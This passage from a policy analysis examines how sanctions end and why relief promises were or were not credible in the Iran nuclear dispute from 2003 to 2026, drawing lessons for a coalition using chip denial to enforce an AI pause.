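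A state facing chip denial would have similar reasons to consider future demands. If it expects its own chip industry to catch up within a few years, it has less to fear from the coalition's next demand, and Sechser's finding suggests it might concede more easily. But the same expectation makes the current ban easier to endure, so overall it could make the state either more or less likely to concede.

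All of this evidence concerns military threats. Truman's threat to stop supplying the French army in 1945, a much closer parallel to chip denial, would not qualify for Sechser's dataset because it involved no threat of force. Only 24 of the 210 cases had more than one state making the threat, so the data contain few examples of coalitions trying to hold together. The latest cases date from 2001, long before any government tried to slow another country's AI development by withholding chips.

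### How sanctions end

Sanctions resemble chip denial more closely, because somebody has to act to lift them. Until recently, researchers mostly studied how sanctions begin and whether they work. In *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, Attia and Grauvogel (2023) used official documents to record how they end. Their dataset covers sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations, and includes any expiry date, review procedure or stated requirement for lifting the measures. They report that more than 73% of 399 cases had ended by 2018.

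That figure might reassure a target, but it does not mean that the target gains by complying. The German research institute GIGA, which hosted the project, reports in *The Termination of International Sanctions* that fewer than a third of cases end with the target giving in completely. Together the two figures imply that in roughly 40% of all cases or more, the sanctioning government lifted sanctions without getting everything it wanted. Fewer than half of sanctions end with even partial compliance (GIGA 2019). A target that knows this record may decide to wait. In the target's calculation, the record lowers *p*, the chance that denial continues if the target refuses, and so reduces the reward for giving in.

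The share of sanctions that end is also a weaker measure of the target's situation than it seems. When several governments or organisations sanction the same country, Attia and Grauvogel (2021) enter a separate case for each. A country could thus appear as a case of successful termination for the European Union while American sanctions continued. A single holder of a chokepoint can keep part of a chip ban in place, so the target would care about when the last government lifts its controls.

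Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions were shorter when the requirements for ending them were clearly stated. This is the closest statistical evidence for the value of exit terms, and it is encouraging, but duration is an imperfect measure of compliance. Sanctions can end early because the target met the conditions or because the sender gave up. Governments with modest demands may also find it easier to write clear conditions, so the modest demands may explain why those sanctions ended early. The conditions were not randomly assigned, whereas China's record was in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues.

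Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals. This is consistent with targets losing interest in complying once the demands start to change, as Schelling's gunman example implies. A long dispute could also cause the change in goals, since it gives governments more time to reconsider what they want.

Investment in monitoring was also associated with longer sanctions, which is awkward for supporters of an AI pause because any pause would need inspectors. Monitoring may uncover violations that would otherwise be missed, or governments may invest in it mainly in disputes they already expect to be difficult. If the first explanation is right, inspections could make relief harder to obtain even for a target that is mostly complying, and the coalition would need to decide beforehand which violations were serious enough to block relief.

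GIGA reports that targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics unstable, and that senders were more likely to give up when they were politically close to the target or had a change of leadership. A large, stable country would therefore be an unpromising target for chip denial, and it might hold out until a coalition member holds an election.

GIGA's *Easier in than out* (2019) suggests easing sanctions gradually, with clear and feasible milestones, to encourage incremental change. Small steps would let a target see the sender keep its word before giving up much itself, which Schelling thought compellence lacked. The recommendation is sensible, but the figures on duration do not show how many more targets would comply if senders followed it.

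Even less is known about reversals, in which a government eases sanctions and then tightens them again. Grauvogel and Attia, in *How do international sanctions end?*, argue that the traditional bargaining model gives too little weight to these reversals. No one seems to have measured whether restoring sanctions on one compliant target makes the next target harder to persuade. The closest test is the hypothetical Vietnam deal, in which China's treatment of one country changed how Americans thought the United States should respond.

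## Iran to 2015: how sanctions relief became believable enough for a deal

Datasets record when governments lifted sanctions, but not what the targets expected beforehand. The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme reveals more about those expectations, because Iran faced heavy pressure for more than a decade while its prospects of relief rose and fell. Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003, then resisted the pressure for years. In July 2015 it accepted the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, which limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

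The dispute centred on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs need about 90%. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce either, so outsiders have to check how the owner uses them, as with a data centre.

### A retreat without a promise

By Pauly's account, Iran adopted a plan in 1999 or early 2000 to build five nuclear warheads, and its leaders wanted to test a device by 2003. In August 2002, satellite images exposed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz. The following spring, American forces conquered Iraq in three weeks. Washington had justified the war by citing weapons programmes that Iraq did not have. American troops were now near the eastern and western borders of Iran, which did have a weapons programme.

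In the autumn of 2003 Iran secretly dissolved the organisation that ran the weapons plan and gave up the test. It also publicly suspended enrichment and accepted stricter inspections by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Bush administration had promised nothing in return. Iran reportedly sent Washington a letter proposing wide-ranging talks, and its first request was that the United States stop supporting regime change in Iran. Washington did not reply.

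Pauly concedes that his theory fails this test. The target's loss *d* in the formula for complying now included the possible destruction of the regime, so even a small reduction in the risk of invasion could outweigh the value of the weapons plan. A believable promise is therefore not always necessary for compliance.

But Iran gave up less than it seemed to. IAEA records and Iranian files that Israeli agents stole in 2018 show that Iran split the research into open and hidden parts and continued some of it. Iranian scientists were still modelling nuclear explosions on computers in 2009. A coalition seeking an AI pause should expect less from threats alone than Washington got in 2003, because it would be threatening a chip shortage rather than an invasion and would want its inspectors to see the target comply.

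The public suspension fits the theory somewhat better. Iran wanted to keep its case away from the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany were holding off a referral while Iran cooperated. The IAEA's board did not refer Iran to the Council while the suspension lasted.

### Pressure without reassurance, then the reverse

The three European governments negotiated with Iran from 2003 to 2005 but could not promise American restraint, which mattered most to Iran. The United States stayed out of the talks and President Bush opposed any Iranian enrichment, so Iran had little reason to think a deal with Europe would hold Washington back. It rejected the Europeans' final offer in August 2005 and restarted enrichment activities. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed in December.

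The United States had joined the talks by then, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said "security assurances are not on the table". Iran's representative at the IAEA complained that the more his country cooperated, the harsher the response became. Diplomats have other reasons to say such things, so his complaint is only modest evidence of what Iran's leaders believed.

In 2009, President Obama tried to reassure Iran by holding back new sanctions, recording a message for the Iranian New Year and writing twice to the supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei. Khamenei answered the first letter but ignored the proposal for direct talks. President Ahmadinejad then turned down an offer to exchange Iranian uranium for reactor fuel, after critics at home called him weak. Pauly concludes that sanctions did not yet hurt enough and that conditions for a believable promise were still missing. The year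 was also a bad time to test reassurance, because a disputed election in June had led to unrest and a crackdown.

### What the sanctions cost Iran

Pressure on Iran increased sharply from 2010. That June, a Security Council resolution linked Iran's oil income to its nuclear activities, which gave the European Union grounds to ban Iranian oil in 2012. The EU also cut Iran off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American laws threatened to shut foreign banks out of the United States if they dealt with Iran's central bank, and from August 2012 American laws also locked Iran's oil earnings in restricted accounts. Sanctions extended to shipping and its insurers in January 2013.

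The figures Pauly collects show how much sanctions hurt Iran. Its crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. The currency lost 56% of its value over the same two years, and inflation reached 40%. Analysts estimated in 2015 that the economy was 10–15% smaller than it would have been without sanctions, although mismanagement had made the damage worse. During his 2013 presidential campaign, Hassan Rouhani told voters that running centrifuges was good only if people could also make a living.

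The United States also increased military pressure by moving aircraft to the region and deploying a bomb meant to reach Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built into a mountainside.

### An interim deal paid in instalments

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. In August 2013, after Rouhani had won Iran's presidential election, the United States said it would consider letting Iran keep a very limited enrichment programme under close inspection. That November Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, known together as the E3/EU+3. The deal, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), was to last six months while the parties negotiated a full agreement.

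Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, install no more centrifuges and leave idle the ones it was not already using, which were about half of the machines at Natanz and three quarters of those at Fordow. It also froze the main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Inspectors gained daily access to both enrichment plants.

Iran's most worrying material was its uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Reaching that level takes about 90% of the effort of making bomb-grade uranium (Kerr and Katzman 2018, *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*). Iran promised to dilute half of this stock and convert the rest into a form unsuitable for further enrichment.

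In return, the United States and the EU suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in precious metals. Washington also suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry, and it stopped pressing the remaining buyers of Iranian oil to buy less. Iran would also recover $4.2 billion of its own money. USIP's *White House* (2014), a government statement that the United States Institute of Peace republished, gives the schedule:

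| Date in 2014 | Payment | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | |
| 1 March | $450 million | Iran has done half of the promised dilution |
| 7 March | $550 million | |
| 10 April | $550 million | |
| 15 April | $450 million | Iran has finished the dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | |
| 17 June | $550 million | |
| 20 July | $550 million | Iran has met all its commitments |

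All the payments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its side of the deal. The White House valued the whole package at $6–7 billion, while about $100 billion of Iran's foreign reserves remained blocked or restricted.

In the Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014), Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House, explains why the two sides ordered their concessions as they did. On the first day, both took steps they could undo within days, such as pausing some enrichment and suspending some sanctions. Diluting uranium and releasing money are harder to reverse, so the two sides exchanged those concessions gradually. Either could then stop partway and still have something to bargain with.

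The instalments also began to build a record of kept promises. The parties extended the deal twice in 2014, and Iran kept repatriating $700 million a month. In November 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said both sides had carried out their commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. By the time negotiators finished the JCPOA, Iran had been receiving payments for more than seventeen months.

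However, this record concerned only one American administration. In the interim deal, the EU pledged to impose no new nuclear sanctions, while the American pledge covered only the administration, "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress".

### Separating nuclear sanctions from the others

Pauly argues that the powers made relief believable by using all three of his remedies. Most of his evidence about Iranian thinking comes from interviews with American officials, who had reason to defend their own diplomacy, so their accounts are more credible where the agreement or Iran's conduct supports them.

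Jake Sullivan, who took part in the secret talks, recalled that Iran's negotiators feared a "bait and switch" that would keep existing sanctions in force. Since 1979 the United States had punished Iran over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as its nuclear work, often using whatever legal power was available. Officials had designated Iran's central bank a money-laundering concern, although Samore admitted that the nuclear programme was the real target. Robert Einhorn, who helped design the sanctions, said American officials had left the promise to lift them "implicit" when they recruited partners. They had built up pressure without deciding how to remove it, an example of the assurance dilemma.

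The negotiators limited the talks to the nuclear issue, so they had to decide which sanctions counted as nuclear. They left the money-laundering designation of Iran's central bank in place but agreed to unfreeze the bank's foreign assets and reconnect it to SWIFT. Earlier UN resolutions had combined nuclear and missile restrictions, so the powers wrote a new one that ended the old sanctions and kept limits on missiles. Iran would not settle without the new resolution, and its wording was the last issue the negotiators resolved.

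Iran also obtained annexes listing the sanctions and organisations that relief would cover. In the JCPOA, the powers promised not to replace the sanctions they lifted with "discriminatory regulatory and procedural requirements", but they did not promise to refrain from new sanctions over missiles or terrorism. Still, separating the demands is the best supported of Pauly's remedies in this case, because Iran held out for it and the agreement includes it.

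### What Congress and Israel could undo

Most American sanctions were in laws that only Congress could repeal, and Obama did not have the Senate votes for a treaty. He planned to suspend the sanctions with waivers those laws allowed. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could cancel such an agreement with "the stroke of a pen". Congress could also pass new sanctions straight away.

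The administration responded by negotiating the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) with Congress. Opponents of a deal had wanted the president to certify regularly that Iran was not supporting terrorism, which would again have tied nuclear relief to another demand. The compromise let Congress review the deal and vote to reject it. The deal would stand if Congress did nothing. The president could also veto a rejection, so opponents would need two thirds of both chambers to block relief. The Senate passed the bill 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25 in May 2015, two months before the negotiators finished. Kerr and Katzman report that the review period ended on 17 September without a resolution of disapproval.

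Pauly thinks INARA reassured Iran, and Einhorn told him that it "essentially guaranteed" that the deal would take effect. Rosaleen Carroll, writing for the Stimson Center (2024), sees the act as a weakness. It also required the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days. He could refuse without evidence, and Congress could then use a fast procedure to restore sanctions. Both views are right, because INARA made it very likely that relief would begin but did little to make it last.

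Iran saw this gap. Richard Nephew, a State Department sanctions official, recalled the Iranians asking what would happen if a Republican won the presidency. The Americans answered that US agreements tended to survive changes of government, and that the rest of the world would criticise a president who abandoned this one. Colin Kahl, an adviser to the vice-president, believed Iran expected the other powers to restrain the United States, or at least to leave it isolated.

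Israel could have wrecked a deal by bombing Iran, and its ministers seriously considered an attack between 2010 and 2012. Washington refused to supply the refuelling aircraft and heavy bombs that an effective attack would have required. It also shared its military plans to persuade Israel that it could leave any attack to the United States. Senior American officials visited so often that Israel would have struggled to find a time to strike without embarrassing its ally. By the autumn of 2012, reports of an imminent attack had faded.

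Pauly points out that Iran came to negotiations ready to concede only after the danger of an Israeli attack had passed, which is hard to explain if threats alone moved it. But economic sanctions and American military preparations were growing as that danger receded, so the total pressure may not have fallen. Kahl said that the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If so, they had no reason to fear that Israel would act on its own, and restraining Israel could reassure them only about American intentions.

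### What Washington already knew

Iran had always denied trying to build a bomb, and confessing might have strengthened the case for punishing it. In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed report on Iran's suspected weapons research, using intelligence from the United States and at least ten other countries. American negotiators decided they already knew enough and did not need Iran to confess.

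The JCPOA therefore gave Iran until 15 October 2015 to complete steps for answering the IAEA's questions. The agency would publish a final assessment by 15 December, "with a view to closing the issue". Iran conceded very little. It did not deny its well-known dealings with the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and it allowed environmental sampling at a military site where the IAEA suspected explosives tests.

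To check how much the powers had known, Pauly compared the IAEA's reports with the files that Israel later stole from Iran. Most of the research in the files was already in the reports. The exceptions included additional foreign bomb designs and an unfinished underground plant whose purpose the intelligence agencies had missed. He found no declassified record of Washington showing its evidence to Iran, so this part of his argument relies on inference. The public report may have been enough, since Iran could read in it what its opponents knew.

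The powers could overlook past work because the agreement limited what Iran did next. A pause coalition could likewise ignore a target's earlier training runs, but not an undeclared data centre that the target could still use.

### The bargain in numbers

Under the JCPOA, Iran accepted these main limits on enrichment:

| | Before the interim deal | Under the JCPOA | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
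| Stock of enriched uranium | Enough for up to eight bombs if enriched further | 300 kg | 15 years |
| First-generation centrifuges at Natanz | About 15,400, of which 8,800 were enriching | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Fordow | Enriching uranium | 1,044 centrifuges, with no uranium enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild the Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to let inspectors monitor its production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. Kerr and Katzman report that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

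The form of relief depended on who had imposed the sanctions:

| Sanctions | Treatment under the JCPOA |
|---|---|
| UN nuclear sanctions | Ended, with arms restrictions kept for five years and a voluntary missile restriction for up to eight |
| EU economic and financial sanctions over the nuclear programme | Ended |
| Remaining EU proliferation sanctions | To end within eight years |
| US nuclear-related sanctions | Suspended where they rested on statutes, with several executive orders ended |
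| US sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, and most limits on direct trade | Kept |

The American administration would ask Congress to repeal the suspended sanctions within eight years. Negotiators settled on the word "lifted" after arguing over whether to call the relief "suspension", as the Americans preferred, or "termination", as the Iranians wanted.

Relief would start when the IAEA verified that Iran had carried out the required nuclear steps, which included removing most of its centrifuges and shipping out most of its enriched uranium. The interim deal had provided relief in small stages, but this time Iran had to make its largest concessions before receiving the largest reward. It would therefore have to rely on the other side's word after giving up most of its leverage.

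### Other explanations for the deal

New leaders clearly helped. Iran signed the interim deal three months after Rouhani took office. Pauly objects that the Oman channel had opened a year earlier, under Ahmadinejad, but agreeing to talk is a much smaller concession than agreeing to dismantle centrifuges. A stronger objection is that the sanctions may have helped elect Rouhani, who had campaigned on obtaining relief. Khamenei was also supreme leader throughout, and Obama had been in office since 2009 without getting a deal.

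In The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives more credit to the West's acceptance of enrichment. He writes that Iran offered broadly the same concessions in 2005, when it faced no nuclear sanctions, and that the West rejected them because it wanted enrichment to stop. He adds that Iran agreed to new talks in January 2012, nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its oil sanctions and after the West dropped its demand that Iran suspend enrichment first. The parties met five times in the following year and seem to have made little progress, even as the sanctions began to hurt Iran.

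Pauly answers that the six powers had indicated as early as 2006 that Iran might eventually keep some enrichment, yet Iran still held out for years. But the 2006 proposal required Iran to suspend enrichment first and offered only a later review. The American offer of August 2013 was more direct, and an interim deal promising a "mutually defined enrichment programme" followed within months. In the formula, letting Iran keep some enrichment lowered *v*, the value of what it had to give up, while separating the sanctions lowered *q*, the chance of punishment after compliance. Both changes made agreement more attractive, and the case cannot show which mattered more.

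It is also hard to rule out from these years that pressure alone produced the deal. Pauly rates the severity and credibility of the threats as medium before 2012 and high afterwards, so they rose just as American promises became more believable. His best evidence against the pressure-only view comes from after 2018, when Iran responded with defiance to similar economic pain without a believable promise. Within the period up to 2015, the most useful comparison is between Iran's partial and largely hidden retreat under extreme pressure in 2003 and its acceptance in 2015, after pressure was combined with some assurance, of limits that inspectors could verify.

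Iran could accept the terms of sanctions relief without trusting the United States. In April 2015 Khamenei warned his officials that the other side would laugh at them once it had what it wanted, but he still let them finish the deal three months later. Refusing would have meant continued sanctions on an economy that had already lost at least a tenth of its output.

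## Iran after 2015: relief that fell short, was withdrawn and was offered again

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first nuclear steps the JCPOA required, and the powers lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran now depended on the other side to deliver the relief, keep it in place and not bring back the UN sanctions. Over the following decade the relief fell short, it was withdrawn, and the UN sanctions returned, each for a different reason.

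### Why the banks stayed away

Iran's oil exports, which sanctions had roughly halved, recovered fast and were back at about 2.5 million barrels a day before American sanctions returned in 2018, according to US government figures in Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022). Iran's trade with the European Union grew from less than €8 billion in 2015 to more than €20 billion in 2017.

Banking and investment lagged far behind. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said in Washington that his country had gained "almost nothing" from the deal. He was pressing for more relief, and he seems to have exaggerated, given the oil figures. But Iranian companies struggled to find a large foreign bank that would handle their payments or finance a project.

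European banks had several reasons to refuse Iranian business. The deal lifted many "secondary" US sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with Iran, but kept most of the "primary" ones, which bind Americans. International dollar payments normally pass through American banks, so Iran still could not use dollars, the main currency of the oil trade. A European bank could take Iranian business in euros, but it had to make sure that no American employee, branch or computer system was involved.

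A mistake could cost a bank far more than it would earn from Iranian customers. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the American authorities almost $9 billion for moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Banks also had to check who their customers were, because Washington kept its sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with extensive business interests. A lender that financed a port or a phone network might later discover that the Guards owned a share. Iran's own laws made such checks harder. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had long kept Iran on its blacklist. It suspended its strictest measures in 2016 to give Iran time for reforms, then restored them in 2020 because bills to join two international conventions had stalled in Tehran. European officials told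 Crisis Group in 2021 that the blacklisting would deter businesses and slow the return of Iranian banks to SWIFT even if the United States lifted its sanctions again.

In May 2016 Obama's secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London and assured them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing so. Levey, who had earlier run the Treasury office that built up the sanctions, objected that Washington was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do.

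Iran's aircraft orders show how little some of the relief produced. In December 2016 Iran's national airline finalised orders for 100 planes from Airbus and 80 from Boeing. Both manufacturers needed American licences, Airbus because its planes contain American parts. By the time Washington cancelled the licences in 2018, Airbus had delivered three planes and Boeing none. Such orders take years to fill, but the airline also had trouble finding lenders.

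The banks hesitated partly because they doubted that sanctions relief would last. A ten-year loan would long outlast the waivers that made it legal, and Donald Trump was campaigning for president on a promise to dismantle the deal. These doubts reduced the relief Iran received. Similar doubts might limit the relief from lifting a chip ban if chipmakers hesitated to reserve production for a market that a new ban could close.

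The IAEA found that Iran nevertheless kept to the deal's main limits during these years, except that in 2016 it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a reactor material. Disappointing relief was evidently enough to keep Iran complying for a while, at least when oil money was coming in and it could hope for more.

### How one president ended the relief

Obama had suspended the statutory sanctions with waivers that lasted only a few months, so his successor had to keep renewing them. Trump did so through 2017, although in October he refused to certify the deal under INARA. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA, which he could do without a vote in Congress. The sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November, which gave foreign companies time to leave Iran.

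Two weeks after the announcement, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands. Iran would have to stop all enrichment, and also withdraw its forces from Syria, end its support for armed groups abroad and stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Pompeo again tied the nuclear sanctions to other disputes that the negotiators of 2015 had carefully kept separate.

Nuclear sanctions also became harder to separate from other sanctions. By Pompeo's count, which Crisis Group cites, the administration made more than 1,500 designations of Iranian and related targets. Some restored sanctions the JCPOA had lifted and others were new. In September 2019 the Treasury sanctioned Iran's central bank under a counter-terrorism order, so a later president who wanted to restore nuclear relief would also have to defend lifting a terrorism sanction.

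Trade with the EU fell from more than €18 billion in 2018 to €5 billion in 2019, and Iran's oil exports averaged only about 400,000 barrels a day in 2020. Iran waited a year before it began to break the limits, then went further in steps:

| Date | Iran's step | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stops observing the caps on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | Washington ends the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
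| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300 kg stock limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit | |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research | |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow | |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges | An American drone kills the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% at Fordow | Assassins kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and parliament orders an expansion of the programme |
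| February 2021 | Restricts inspections | The two-month deadline that parliament set for sanctions relief runs out |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% at Natanz | Saboteurs destroy thousands of centrifuges there |

Crisis Group estimates that enriching uranium to 60% takes 99% of the effort needed to make bomb-grade material. By November 2021 Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was about twelve times the JCPOA limit and included 17.7 kg enriched to 60%. Its engineers had also learned to produce highly enriched uranium with advanced centrifuges, and no later deal could undo that knowledge.

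The loss of relief probably caused Iran's first breaches. Iran had complied for more than two years before the American withdrawal, and for another year afterward while Europe tried to make up for the lost trade. It called its steps "remedial" and "reversible", and argued that the JCPOA allowed it to suspend some commitments if the other side stopped meeting its own. It also announced each step and left the inspectors in place, which a government racing to build a bomb would be unlikely to do.

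The larger jumps of 2021 are harder to attribute. Parliament ordered enrichment to 20% the week after Fakhrizadeh's death, and the government announced 60% immediately after the sabotage at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. The new law also set a deadline for sanctions relief, so it reflected anger over the lost relief as well as the killing. Iran may also have wanted bargaining power, because President-elect Joe Biden had promised to rejoin the deal. Nobody can know what Iran would have done later in the decade if the United States had stayed in the deal.

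### A payment channel that almost nobody used

In 2015 American officials told Iran that world opinion would restrain a president who wanted to leave the nuclear deal. European governments objected in 2018, and the EU forbade its companies to obey the restored American sanctions, but companies with American customers left Iran anyway.

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a trading company, INSTEX, so that Europeans could trade with Iran without any bank having to make a payment across the Iranian border. If a German firm sold medicine to an Iranian hospital and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, the French firm would pay the German one, and the hospital would pay the pistachio grower.

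INSTEX needed trade in both directions, but American sanctions had stopped Europe from buying Iran's main export, oil. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020, and its owners decided to close it in 2023.

Crisis Group attributes much of INSTEX's failure to a lack of Iranian funds. Iran's central bank announced in January 2021 that it would not move money into INSTEX just to import goods it could already get elsewhere, while European officials accused Iran of stalling. A Swiss channel for humanitarian goods had a similar problem. A Swiss official said Iran had foreign reserves it could have spent through the channel but feared it could not replace them. Both schemes failed partly because Iran would not risk scarce money on relief it did not trust.

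### The guarantee that Iran wanted

Biden took office in January 2021 intending to rejoin the JCPOA, but he kept Trump's sanctions in force while the two sides negotiated. Six rounds of indirect talks in Vienna between April and June produced the outline of a compromise. Then Iranians elected a conservative president, Ebrahim Raisi, and the talks stopped for five months.

Raisi's government wanted an assurance that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. A treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested in the *Financial Times* that Congress could at least make a political statement of support. The next month 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would not back the agreement under negotiation.

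Crisis Group had proposed that Biden make a more modest promise, that Washington would not obstruct trade allowed by the deal as long as he was in office and Iran complied. He could have kept that promise, but it would have covered only the three years left in his term, which is too short for a company deciding whether to build a refinery.

Iran also sought protection that did not rely on American promises. It wanted to store its advanced centrifuges in Iran instead of destroying them, so that it could resume enrichment quickly if the United States left the deal again. Pauly's theory supports such mutual leverage. But Washington wanted the deal to lengthen the time Iran would need to make bomb material, and usable machines in storage would shorten it.

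The powers had decided in 2015 to overlook Iran's past weapons research, but this worked only until new evidence emerged. After stealing the archive in 2018, Israel shared it with the IAEA, and by 2021 inspectors were investigating possible undeclared nuclear material or activities at four sites. Iran made ending the investigation a condition for returning to the JCPOA. Its former ambassador to the IAEA told Crisis Group that he feared "a never-ending loop" of new inquiries. A senior agency official replied that the IAEA "never closes anything", because it has to examine credible new information wherever it comes from.

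The two sides came close to an agreement in March 2022 and again in August. They could not agree on the investigation or the guarantee, and they argued for months over whether the United States would remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organisations. By the end of the year, Iran's crackdown on mass protests and its supply of drones to Russia had made a deal much less attractive to Western governments.

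It is unclear how much the missing guarantee mattered. Raisi's government believed that Iran had already survived the worst of the sanctions. Oil exports had climbed back to around a million barrels a day in 2021, mostly to China, and the government's first draft budget assumed no relief. A government that places little value on relief has little to lose by insisting on a very strong guarantee, so the demand may have reflected weak interest in relief as well as distrust.

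### Was the 2015 deal too generous?

Many of the deal's opponents thought it deserved to end. They objected mainly that Iran had received lasting benefits in exchange for temporary limits. Once the main caps expired, after ten to fifteen years, Iran could build an industrial enrichment programme without breaking the agreement, and by then years of trade would have made it richer and less vulnerable to new sanctions.

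Opponents also disliked what Iran could do with the money from sanctions relief. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew estimated in 2015 that Iran would gain free use of about $50 billion of its reserves abroad. The JCPOA did not stop Iran from spending this on missiles or on allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. In Crisis Group's judgement, Israel's leaders seemed more worried in 2021 about the income Iran would get from a revived deal than about the uranium it was already enriching. Such critics wanted to keep up the pressure until Iran gave up enrichment permanently.

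Defenders of the deal answered that some obligations would last much longer, including the monitoring of uranium ore for 25 years and Iran's permanent duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb. They added that fifteen years would have left time to negotiate a successor. Above all, they pointed out that the deal would have limited enrichment until 2031. Without the deal, Iran passed those limits in 2019, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

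The critics reply that most of this growth came under Biden, who enforced the oil sanctions less strictly. They have a point about the timing, since Iran took its most dangerous steps after Trump had lost the 2020 election. But Iran broke the main limits in 2019, while American pressure was still increasing, and that pressure had produced neither a better deal nor formal talks by the time Trump left office. This record weakens the claim that sanctions alone would win permanent limits more than it weakens the claim that the original limits were set to expire too soon.

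The dispute over the deal's terms also affected how long the relief could last. When half of a country's politicians think a deal gives too much away, the next government has a reason to abandon it. Longer limits on Iran's nuclear program might have won over enough Republicans to protect the relief, but Iran might then have refused to sign.

### Snapback: restoring UN sanctions without a majority

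The 2018 withdrawal left the UN sanctions lifted. To impose sanctions, the Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran if it cheated. The negotiators dealt with this through a procedure called snapback, which Security Council Resolution 2231 set out in July 2015:

1. A participant in the JCPOA notifies the Council that another participant is guilty of "significant non-performance".
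2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the sanctions relief.
3. If it adopts none, the earlier UN sanctions apply again.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back alone. This made it safer for them to lift sanctions, but Iran's UN relief depended on the restraint of each of them. Iran obtained some protection in return. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, and Iran declared that it would treat their return as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. The procedure would also expire on 18 October 2025.

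The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mostly arguing that a state that had left the deal could not claim a participant's rights, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany made their own notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired. They had offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. According to the three European governments, the UN sanctions came back into force on 28 September.

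Iran, Russia and China maintain that the Europeans did not validly restore UN sanctions. They argue that the Europeans had broken their own trade commitments and had not properly completed the JCPOA's dispute procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and the old sanctions ended with it. The Europeans answer that they started the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran had been in breach for months. Their legal position was at least stronger than the American one in 2020, because they had never left the deal.

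The expiry date was meant to assure Iran that the threat of snapback would end, but as it approached, it gave the Europeans a reason to act while they still could. Snapback also lets one government restore the sanctions, while ending them again takes a new resolution that no permanent member vetoes. When Washington and Tehran reached an interim agreement in June 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) noted that economic relief would have to go through a deeply divided Security Council.

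### Two attacks and an interim agreement

Israel and the United States bombed Iran before the Europeans invoked snapback. Trump had opened talks on a new nuclear agreement in April 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the sixth round was due. American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and a site near Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran had not agreed to end enrichment, as Washington wanted, so it was not attacked after complying. But being attacked during negotiations could hardly have encouraged Iran to think that negotiating would keep it safe.

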